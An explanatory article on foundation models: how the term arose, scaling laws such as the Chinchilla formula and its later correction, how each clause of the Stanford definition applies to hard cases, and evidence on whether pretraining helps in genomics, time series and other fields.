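# Foundation models: what the term means, and whether their abilities can be predicted as they grow

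## How machine-learning systems were built before, and what pretraining changed

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data, which its developers or others can then adapt to many tasks. GPT, Claude and Gemini, the models behind the best-known chatbots, are foundation models. So is BERT, a much smaller language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers at Stanford University proposed the name in 2021. Since then, people have debated which models count as foundation models and whether anyone can predict what a larger model will be able to do. Both questions require some knowledge of how people built earlier systems.

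Before machine learning, a programmer had to spell out every step from input to output. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) describes the resulting "expert systems" as costly and brittle for that reason. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead, and an algorithm works out the steps. How much people must supply besides the examples has changed a great deal. One example is sentiment classification, the task of sorting text by whether it is favourable, such as a shop's thousands of customer reviews. Researchers have built systems for this task in four quite different ways.

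### Hand-written features and a simple classifier

An obvious way for a program to judge whether a film review is positive or negative is to count telltale words. In 2002, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested this in *Thumbs up?*. They asked two computer science students to list positive words, such as "dazzling" and "gripping", and negative ones, such as "awful" and "boring", and had a program count how often they appeared. On 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, one student's lists classified 58% correctly and the other's 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

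The researchers then used an algorithm to weight the words. They took the 16,165 words that occurred at least four times in the collection and turned each review into a row of numbers, one for each word. Each number is a feature, a measurable property of the input, such as whether the word "still" occurs. From these rows and the correct answers, standard learning algorithms learned how strongly each feature indicates a positive or negative review. To classify a new review, such a classifier in effect adds up the weights of the review's words. The best version classified 82.9% of reviews correctly.

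The system needed only a modest amount of data, and reviewers' star ratings supplied the answers. Most of the ingenuity went into the features. Recording only whether a word occurs, and not how often, raised one algorithm's accuracy from 72.8% to 82.9%. Marking every word between a "not" and the next punctuation mark, so that the "good" in "not very good" became its own feature, made almost no difference. The system learned only the weights, so it could not use anything the features left out. The paper illustrates the problem with "How could anyone sit through this movie?", a negative sentence in which no single word is negative.

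### A deep network trained on labelled reviews

Deep neural networks came back into favour around 2010. Each is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, called parameters, and passes the results on. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct answer, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

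The network now takes in the words of a review unaltered and in order, and its layers learn to compute their own features. Nobody has to invent a special mark for negation, because the network can learn from examples how "not" affects the words after it. People design the architecture, meaning the number and type of layers and the connections between them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term, credits this approach with massive gains on standard tests.

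This method needs a lot of labelled data. The network starts with random parameters, so "dull" and "tedious" are initially no more related in it than any other two words. It must learn everything about English from the labels, and one label per review carries very little information. In *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023) list the sizes of two widely used training sets: 22,500 film reviews from IMDb and 504,000 business reviews from Yelp. Sets this large are possible because the reviewers' star ratings serve as labels. A hospital that wants to sort letters from patients has no star ratings, so it must pay people to read and label the letters. If the shop next wants to find complaints about late delivery, it needs new labels and, in the pure form of this method, a new network.

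### A pretrained model, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples

Transfer learning means using what a model has learned on one task for another. In image recognition this was routine well before the Stanford report. Engineers trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then continued training it on a smaller set of pictures for their own task. The first stage is called pretraining and the second is called fine-tuning. But people had to label the photographs, and the cost of labelling limited how large the first stage could become.

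Self-supervised learning removes the limit that labelling puts on training data, because the answers come from the data itself. BERT learned to fill in words hidden from ordinary sentences, such as *I like ___ sprouts*. The GPT models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A 200-word review with one sentiment label gives a supervised network one answer to learn from, while the same review without the label gives a next-word predictor about 200. To predict words well, a model has to learn grammar, word meanings and a fair amount about the world.

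Bommasani and colleagues point out that self-supervision was already dominant in the early days of deep learning, around 2006, but lost ground for about a decade while labelled collections grew. It returned to language processing with word vectors, which gave each word one fixed row of numbers, so "bank" had the same representation whether it meant a river bank or a savings bank. Later models represented words in their context. The Transformer, an architecture published in 2017, made good use of processors that do many calculations at once, and the processors themselves improved about tenfold in four years. Because self-supervision didn't need labels, developers could use all of that computing power to train on more text than any team of annotators could have read.

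To use BERT, the shop replaces the part of the model that guesses hidden words with one that chooses between sentiment labels, then continues training in small steps on its own examples. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, did this with BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT. They trained it on about 5,100 of 6,367 reviews from Turkish online shops, which two annotators had labelled negative, neutral or positive. It classified 83.7% of the other 1,274 correctly. People designed the labelling scheme and chose a few training settings. BERTurk had already learned Turkish from unlabelled text, and it learned from the reviews how these annotators applied the labels.

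Logistic regression on word features, essentially the 2002 method, reached 79.6% on the same test, classifying 52 fewer reviews correctly than the pretrained model. (The comparison includes no deep network trained from scratch.) With five thousand labels, pretraining helped only modestly. It helps more when labels are scarce. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model with 770 million parameters, on only ten film reviews of each kind and measured 91.8% accuracy on a sample of 500 test reviews. Fine-tuning on all 22,500 reviews, more than a thousand times as many, raised accuracy by only about two points, to 93.9%.

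### A large model that only receives an instruction

In the most recent approach, the shop does no training. Someone writes an instruction, for example to answer with one of three words, pastes the review underneath and sends both to a large model. The text sent to the model is called the prompt, and working this way is called prompting. The instruction may come with no solved examples ("zero-shot") or a few ("few-shot"). Doing a new task from what the prompt contains is called in-context learning, a slightly misleading name because the model's parameters don't change and nothing carries over to the next prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the technique widely known in 2020, and its breadth came as a surprise. The shop now needs only a handful of examples or none, and its only design work is choosing the words of the instruction.

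In 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT, given only an instruction, matched a fully fine-tuned T5 at classifying reviews as positive or negative, scoring 94.2% against 93.9% on film reviews and 97.8% against 96.3% on Yelp reviews. It did worse than T5 at grading Yelp reviews on a five-step scale, scoring 52.4% against 65.6%.

Karakaş and Şimşek found the same pattern with newer models. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did best among those that answered every item, but it sorted only 77.3% of reviews correctly into three classes, fewer than logistic regression did. Without the reviews that annotators had labelled neutral, its accuracy rose to 90.8%, about the same as BERTurk's 90.4%. Qwen3 recognised 31% of the neutral reviews and BERTurk 61%, while Llama 3.1, the weakest of the group, labelled 70% of them positive. The errors came more from a lack of information than from a failure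 to understand Turkish. Annotators decide by convention what counts as neutral, and a model can learn that convention from five thousand labelled examples but not from a one-line instruction.

The test covered only six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, with one prompt and no solved examples, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. Other comparisons favour prompting more. The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites one in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without task-specific training, matched and sometimes beat established fine-tuned models. Labels are still useful, but a firm can now have a usable classifier in an afternoon without any, which was impossible with the earlier methods.

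### What each period left to learning, and what it standardised

Bommasani and colleagues describe this history as two parallel trends. In one, people specify less and less of the system themselves. The machine-learning systems of the 1990s learned how to perform a task from data, and deep learning systems learned the features as well. With foundation models, even general functions such as in-context learning arise in training without anyone building them in. They call this "emergence", meaning that behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This sense of the word is broader than the one that became standard a year later.

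The other change is standardisation, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* calls "homogenization". Machine learning standardised the algorithm, so that logistic regression, for example, could sort reviews or predict loan defaults. Deep learning standardised the architecture, so that one network design served many applications, though each application still needed its own trained copy. Foundation models standardise the trained model itself. The paper reports that by 2021 almost all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

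People still design these systems, but the decisions are now made by the few organisations that do the pretraining, and they concern data more than features. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that drew 30% of its training text from books, 10% from news and 4% from the code archive GitHub, with general web pages making up most of the rest. A shop that builds on such a model inherits that mixture without having chosen it.

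Sharing a model lets one improvement reach everyone who builds on it. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that all adapted models also inherit the flaws of the underlying model, which makes it a single point of failure. Schneider adds that the datasets and the companies are concentrated too. A shop, a bank and an employer may all misunderstand the same people because the pretrained model they share misreads a dialect, and none of them can see the cause.

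*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, later tested a version of this worry by looking at people who get a bad result from every system they meet. Its measure divides the observed share of such people by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers' screening programs each wrongly reject one applicant in ten, all three would reject one applicant in a thousand by chance alone. If all three actually reject twenty in a thousand, the measure is 20. Systems that shared training data reliably scored higher. Results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed, and the researchers were surprised that sharing did not always make matters worse. The results depended heavily on how the model was adapted. Training only a simple classifier on top of a frozen model led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning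 the whole model. Inherited flaws are therefore a real risk, but the experiments did not show that every adapted model inherits every flaw.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Once the supply of labeled data no longer limited training, developers had to decide how large a training run to attempt and how to divide the budget. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and N is the number of parameters. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, each a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training.

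The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions in a text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because nobody can foresee every word that a person will write.

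Compute is the arithmetic spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a simple rule estimates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The rule leaves out some smaller items, such as part of the work of comparing tokens with one another, but it is close enough for planning.

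### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its scale. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is the extra loss from its limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

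For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.183 and the data penalty is 0.311, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.311 = 2.18. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the scale of Chinchilla, the penalties fall to 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss falls to 1.94. The table adds Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and a column with the corrected constants discussed below.

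| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion example | 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Loss falls steadily as compute grows, but the improvement is very expensive. A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about a quarter of a point, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right next token from 11% to 14%.

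In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the data, and the industry followed that advice. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should instead grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, was smaller than Gopher and took about the same compute to train, but it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

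### How the fit has been corrected

The constants published in 2022 imply that Chinchilla, the model meant to demonstrate the ideal split between parameters and data, had too many parameters and too little data. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when one per cent more parameters would reduce it as much as one per cent more tokens, so α × A/N^α must equal β × B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the parameter side is 0.028 and the data side is 0.046.

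Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the fault. The Epoch AI research group had no access to the original measurements, so it recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the two sides for Chinchilla come to 0.028 and 0.027, which removes the contradiction. The new constants also lower the implied ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the other two methods in the original paper and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

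Two mistakes explain the bad fit. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before it had found the best values, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Stopping early also made the margins of error too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

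The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up since. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, and showed that the ratio stays near 20 under each interpretation. Developers still depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A firm that expects heavy use will train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheap to run.

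The formula is less reliable when extrapolated. Chinchilla was already more than four times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, and developers use such formulas to extrapolate much further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the DeepMind data well as a whole, but when it is fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

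The fitting itself is a further difficulty. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that quite different sets of constants can match the same small runs almost equally well and then diverge at larger scale. The paper takes four collections of training runs from the literature and searches for alternatives that fit each at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When these alternatives were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, which better software can fix, but on synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. The flatness of the curve makes this worse. Where a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only a quarter of a point, a small difference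 in predicted loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

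## The definition of a foundation model, clause by clause

Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as any model trained on "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt, for instance by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". A downstream task is a job that people give the model after pretraining, such as sorting reviews, as opposed to its pretraining task, such as guessing hidden words. Their examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

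The definition sets no minimum for the amount of data, the number of parameters or the number of tasks, so two people can apply it carefully to the same model and disagree.

### "Broad data"

Breadth here means variety more than quantity, a difference that matters in genomics. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists results for two versions of the Nucleotide Transformer, a model of DNA, each with 500 million parameters. The version trained on 174 billion letters of DNA from many species averaged 0.700 on 18 tasks, while the version trained on 20.5 trillion letters of human DNA averaged 0.625, despite having more than a hundred times as much data. Any two people's genomes are nearly identical, so most of the human data was repetition. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, offers similar evidence,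 as models trained only on microbes transferred poorly to tasks about eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

How much variety is enough remains open. The data need not cover everything, because Bommasani and Liang, in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a reply to early critics of the term, accept models of proteins, speech and molecules as foundation models. A DNA model that has never processed a sentence can therefore qualify. The sensible reading is that the data must be broad for the field in which people will use the model, and breadth in that sense is necessary.

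### "Generally using self-supervision at scale"

The word "generally" means that self-supervision and scale are typical of foundation models but not required. CLIP, one of the three original examples, fits the idea of self-supervision only loosely, since it learned to match pictures with captions that people had written. Nobody wrote the captions as training labels, but the captions served much the same purpose.

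Schneider reads the term more strictly. A table in the paper contrasts foundation models with earlier deep learning and lists their features as very large size, self-supervised training and the ability to follow prompts. If all three were required, BERT would not qualify, because developers adapt it by fine-tuning rather than by written instructions. Schneider still counts BERT as an early foundation model, so the list works better as a description of GPT-3 and its successors than as a definition.

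The definition is just as loose about scale. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while HyenaDNA, a genomic model in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, has 1.6 million. Yet HyenaDNA's best version averaged 0.708 on the 18 DNA tasks, slightly above a Nucleotide Transformer with 2.5 billion parameters. Across the 40 models in *GENEB*, the correlation between size and performance was 0.573, where 1 would mean that the larger model always did better. Bommasani and colleagues write that transfer learning makes foundation models possible and scale makes them powerful, so a small model can be a foundation model, though probably a weak one.

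### "Can be adapted"

Adaptation covers any way of fitting a pretrained model to a particular use, including fine-tuning, prompting and training a simple classifier on top. Taken literally, the clause excludes almost nothing, because anyone can fine-tune any neural network on any task if they have enough examples and accept a poor result. The clause is meaningful only if it requires adaptation to be clearly better or cheaper than training a new model, which researchers can test.

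The clause also explains the name. Bommasani and Liang write that "foundation" refers to a function, because builders lay a foundation first and it is "fundamentally unfinished" until they put something on it. Hardly anyone needs BERT's guesses at hidden words, but other people built useful classifiers and search tools from it. "Foundation model" therefore names a role, like "ingredient" or "spare part", and you can't tell whether a network has that role by inspecting its layers and parameters. The name is not praise, since Bommasani and Liang chose "foundation" over "foundational" partly because a foundation can be shaky, and they thought many existing foundation models were.

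The definition requires only that people *can* adapt the model, whereas this explanation of the name implies that they *must*. The difference hardly mattered in 2021, but it does matter for models that are useful without adaptation.

### "A wide range of downstream tasks"

Whether a model meets this clause depends on how one counts tasks. Foundation models for time series, which are sequences of measurements over time such as hourly electricity demand, are an example. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how developers pretrain such a model on a large, mixed collection of series, then give it the history of a new series, which it forecasts with no change to its parameters. The people who need the forecasts would count forecasting electricity demand and forecasting hospital admissions as two tasks, while a statistician would count them as one task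 with different data.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) supports the statistician's view. It observes that language models generalise to entirely different tasks, while most time-series models generalise only to new series, fields and forecasting horizons. Some time-series models handle more kinds of task. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) tests a single model on four: forecasting, classification, filling gaps in a record and detecting anomalies. Most time-series models handle only one kind of task, and language models handle far more than four.

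Breadth is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is a convention. The requirement is still necessary, because without it every pretrained model would count as a foundation model.

### Hard cases

*Word vectors* fit the wording of the definition surprisingly well. Developers computed them from large amounts of unlabelled text and used them in all sorts of language systems. Bommasani and colleagues still treat them as forerunners, and much of their reasoning is sociological. Before 2019, self-supervised language modelling was one research area among several in language processing, and after BERT nearly the whole field built on it. But the definition doesn't require such wide adoption. A better reason to exclude word vectors is that they supplied so little of the finished system. For each task, someone still had to design and train a network that combined the words into a meaning. Word vectors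 were therefore more a component of models than a model that people adapted, though this is a close call.

An image classifier pretrained on ImageNet counts as a foundation model even though it learns from labels, because self-supervision is usual but not required, and the classifier can be adapted to other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested Swin, a network pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures, on satellite images. After fine-tuning, it averaged 76.7 across nine tasks, while models pretrained on satellite images averaged between 77.0 and 78.8. This transfer from everyday photographs to satellite images is the kind of adaptability the definition requires. The classifier is still a narrow example, because it can only do tasks that involve images.

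Some *protein models* are foundation models and others are not. A structure predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it mainly on shapes that laboratories had measured, and biologists use the output directly. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in hidden words. Researchers then adapt it to predict what a protein does or whether a mutation will damage it, which makes it a foundation model. The structure predictor is not one, even though many biologists rely on it, because they all use it for the same task. It would become one if researchers began to fine-tune it for other purposes, even if the original model stayed the same.

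Companies and laboratories also market *weather, time-series and tabular models* as foundation models. A weather model that only forecasts temperature, wind and rain is a specialised tool, even if it covers the whole planet. One that its owners can fine-tune with little extra training to predict air pollution or wave height has a fair claim to the name. Most time-series models are borderline for the reason already given, and "pretrained forecaster" would describe them more exactly. TabPFN, a tabular model, takes a table in which some answers are missing and predicts them from the completed rows, with no further training. Its developers pretrained it on artificial tables. It performs only one operation, but that operation has many uses because so much of the data in medicine, finance and science comes in tables. TabPFN therefore qualifies if one accepts that artificial data can be broad.

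*A small model distilled from a large one* has learned to imitate the large model's outputs. The definition doesn't specify where a model must come from, and Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can train one foundation model from another, as OpenAI did when it made Codex, a model for writing code, out of GPT-3. Whether a distilled model qualifies depends on how much of the large model's breadth it keeps. A small general-purpose model that learned from a large model's answers on every kind of subject qualifies, but not one that learned only to copy how the large model classifies shop reviews, since that is a finished classifier.

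*A chat product* contains a foundation model but is not one itself. Bommasani and colleagues stress that the model is only one component of a deployed system, alongside other modules, custom rules and filters for harmful output. ChatGPT, for example, is a service with accounts, a search function and safety filters, and OpenAI can replace the model inside it without renaming the product. The distinction matters in practice because a fault may lie in the model or in what the company built around it.

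The last case, *a model of 2026 after heavy reinforcement learning*, still meets every clause of the definition. It was first trained on broad data, and other firms adapt it to their own uses with instructions, tools and sometimes further training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or a person rewards the successful attempts. Developers now do a great deal of this after pretraining, and the resulting model can answer questions and write software without further adaptation. It hardly looks unfinished, so the explanation of the name fits it badly. Such a model is both a product and a foundation, just as a van is a finished vehicle and also the base for an ambulance. Strictly, the pretrained model and the version after reinforcement learning are two separate models, and each can be a foundation for something.

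### Specialised models against ordinary supervised training

If adapting a foundation model has to work better than training a new model from scratch, the two need to be compared. Xu and colleagues did this in genomics, satellite imaging and time series, where they found that many developers had compared their foundation models only with other foundation models. For each of more than fifty tasks, they trained a supervised model using only that task's data.

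For DNA and satellite images, they used a program to automate the work of a careful engineer. It started from standard convolutional networks, an older design that detects local patterns. For each layer, it chose how many neighbouring positions to combine and how far apart to space them. It then tuned the training settings, selected the network that did best on held-back data and trained it. For time series, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones.

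| Field | Tasks | Best foundation model | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (average score, higher is better) | 18 | 0.725, with 1.9 million parameters | 0.761, with up to 10.5 million |
| Satellite images (average score, higher is better) | 9 | 78.80, with 337 million parameters | 77.85, with up to 32.4 million |
| Time series (average error, lower is better) | 28 | 0.538, with 5 million parameters | 0.551, with up to 513 |

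Supervised training beat the foundation models only in genomics, where tasks about histone modifications (chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA) account for much of its lead. In the other two fields the best foundation model stayed slightly ahead, but the margins are tiny given what pretraining costs, and the linear method has only 513 parameters. That method did badly in earlier comparisons because standard software limited it to about five past values. Xu and colleagues let it use up to 512, and its average error was 0.551, against 0.896 for the old automatic version.

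BERT beat supervised language models so clearly that the field switched to fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the three specialised fields had not yet had their "BERT moment".

Several features of the study limit that conclusion. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the satellite models, they got lower scores on older benchmarks than the developers had reported, so they may have understated what those models can do. Some of the time-series models had to forecast without training on the target data, while the linear method was trained on it. Many people also want a foundation model because they have few labels, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fifth of the training data. Only one leading foundation model then beat the supervised method in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. But a fifth of a benchmark can still be a lot of data. *GENEB* used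 as few as ten examples, and in 8 of its 13 task categories the best model was not the one that did best with full data.

Later work on time series is divided. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that a model's forecasts without extra training depended heavily on which fields its pretraining data covered. On unfamiliar real-world data, fine-tuned foundation models were not consistently much better than small dedicated ones. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently improved the forecasts of the models it tested, but it compares them with the same models before fine-tuning, which is an easier comparison. Foundation models did outperform dedicated ones at filling gaps in records. In *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025), a time-series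 version of TabPFN had the lowest average error over 33 tasks without training on any of them, ahead of every model trained specifically for the data.

The clearest success is in medicine. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports on a competition in which 16 of 19 pretrained models ranked above a supervised model trained on the same labelled scans. Two even ranked above a supervised model trained on scans from the test's own domain, though only one of those leads was statistically significant. On the classification task, the best entry scored 21 points higher than the first supervised model and 10.5 points higher than the second, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

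Whether a foundation model outperforms a supervised one seems to depend largely on how well the supervised model suits the task. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) tested two supervised genomic models on many tasks they were not designed for. They did decently on some but were less consistent overall than DNA foundation models. Xu and colleagues avoided that weakness by redesigning their network for every task. A laboratory with one well-labelled problem may do as well without a foundation model, but a laboratory with many small problems can use a foundation model to save a good deal of design work.

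### The same network with and without pretraining

To isolate what pretraining contributes, an experiment has to hold the architecture fixed. It can do this by comparing a pretrained model with a copy whose parameters are still random, rather than with a model of a different design. The random copy is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it turns its input into many different features, and a simple classifier can often find some useful ones among them.

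*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized versions of seven models 183 times. Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 percentage points on average. The pretrained version was more accurate in 127 comparisons, equally accurate in 3 and less accurate in 53. After a correction for testing several models at once, the gain was statistically significant for only one of the seven. The gain did not grow with size across the three versions of MOMENT, averaging 2.29 points for the small version, 1.43 for the base version and 1.76 for the large version.

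Results for EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp, are worse. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output. On four kinds of task, including recognising sleep stages and emotions, a copy of the network with random weights equalled or beat the pretrained one in 9 of 23 comparisons. Pretraining also gave no advantage with a tenth of the labels, where it ought to help most. These results are noisy, as two random copies of the same network differed by 0.03 on average, about as much as several of the gains from pretraining. Freezing the network is also a severe test, and pretraining might help more if the whole network were fine-tuned. Still, an adaptable model should at least benefit from its pretraining, and several of these models do not clearly do so.

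### Whether a model learns the rules behind its data

A more ambitious hope is that a model which predicts well enough will have to learn how its subject works, and will therefore adapt to problems very different from its pretraining task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on the motion of planets. In the 17th century, Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that they move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also solves problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

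The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force across thousands of systems. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to match the model's predictions, once for each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

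General-purpose language models did little better in a small test. The researchers gave three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path with the force filled in at 10 of 450 points, and asked them to fill in the force at the other points. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so the results are weak evidence about these models and even weaker evidence about later ones.

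The same team also trained models on records of the board game Othello, where the hidden rule-governed state is the position on the board. They fine-tuned each model on 100 small artificial datasets in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1, and then measured two things:

- respecting the state: how reliably the model gives the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board;
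- distinguishing the state: how reliably it gives different answers, across the datasets, for sequences that lead to different boards.

A perfect score on both scales is 1. The pretrained Transformer scored 0.703 and 0.624, while the same network without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pretraining had not made the network rely more on the state of the board. Yet the pretrained model's top choice of next move was legal 99.9% of the time. It probably lumps together different boards that allow the same moves, because predicting legal moves doesn't require telling those boards apart.

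Even so, pretraining helped with new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the Transformer to report which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without pretraining. By the ordinary standard of the Stanford definition, this is successful adaptation. A model can be a good base for related tasks without having learned the rules that generated its data, but nobody can tell in advance which new tasks will depend on those rules.

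In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the planetary failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the model. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model initially represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its internal map of space was distorted. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

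This produced a Keplerian model rather than a Newtonian one. With 100 past positions to work from, the network encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It encoded the force precisely (about 0.999) only when it was restricted to the last two positions, which are enough in Newtonian mechanics because they determine the planet's position and velocity.

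The reply does not overturn the original finding. Liu and colleagues measured what they could read out of the network's internal numbers, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what the model did with a new task, and a network may contain information that it does not use. The remedy also made the model's orbit predictions less accurate than those of the version with the longer history, and it depended on the researchers knowing beforehand that two positions suffice. Schneider describes foundation models as needing few built-in assumptions because their data should supply the information. For planetary motion, the model learned ellipses from the data but learned the force only after the researchers built in an assumption.

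## Other names for these models, and the definitions in law

When the Stanford researchers introduced "foundation model" in August 2021, most of the models it covered already had names. Engineers called BERT a language model, a pretrained model or a self-supervised model, depending on which feature they wanted to stress. The researchers considered and rejected all three names.

"Language model" was too narrow, since CLIP works with pictures and other models of the same kind work with proteins or speech. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method. "Pretrained model" suggested, as Bommasani and Liang later explained, that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues also thought that technical names like these did not convey to people outside machine learning how AI development was changing. "General-purpose model" was closer because it conveys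 that the model has many uses, but it does not convey that the model is unfinished.

Bommasani and Liang say the new names they tried included "platform model", "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". They took several weeks to choose, held a tournament between the candidates, and admit that the winner, "foundation model", was not everyone's favourite. Three years later the European Union put the term "general-purpose AI model", a version of a name they had rejected, into law.

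### Objections to the name

The first complaint about the new name was that it hid an existing debate about large language models. In December 2020, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper that criticised these models. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the renaming "an attempt at erasure". She argued that someone who searches for "foundation model" will not find Gebru's dismissal or the criticism that led to it.

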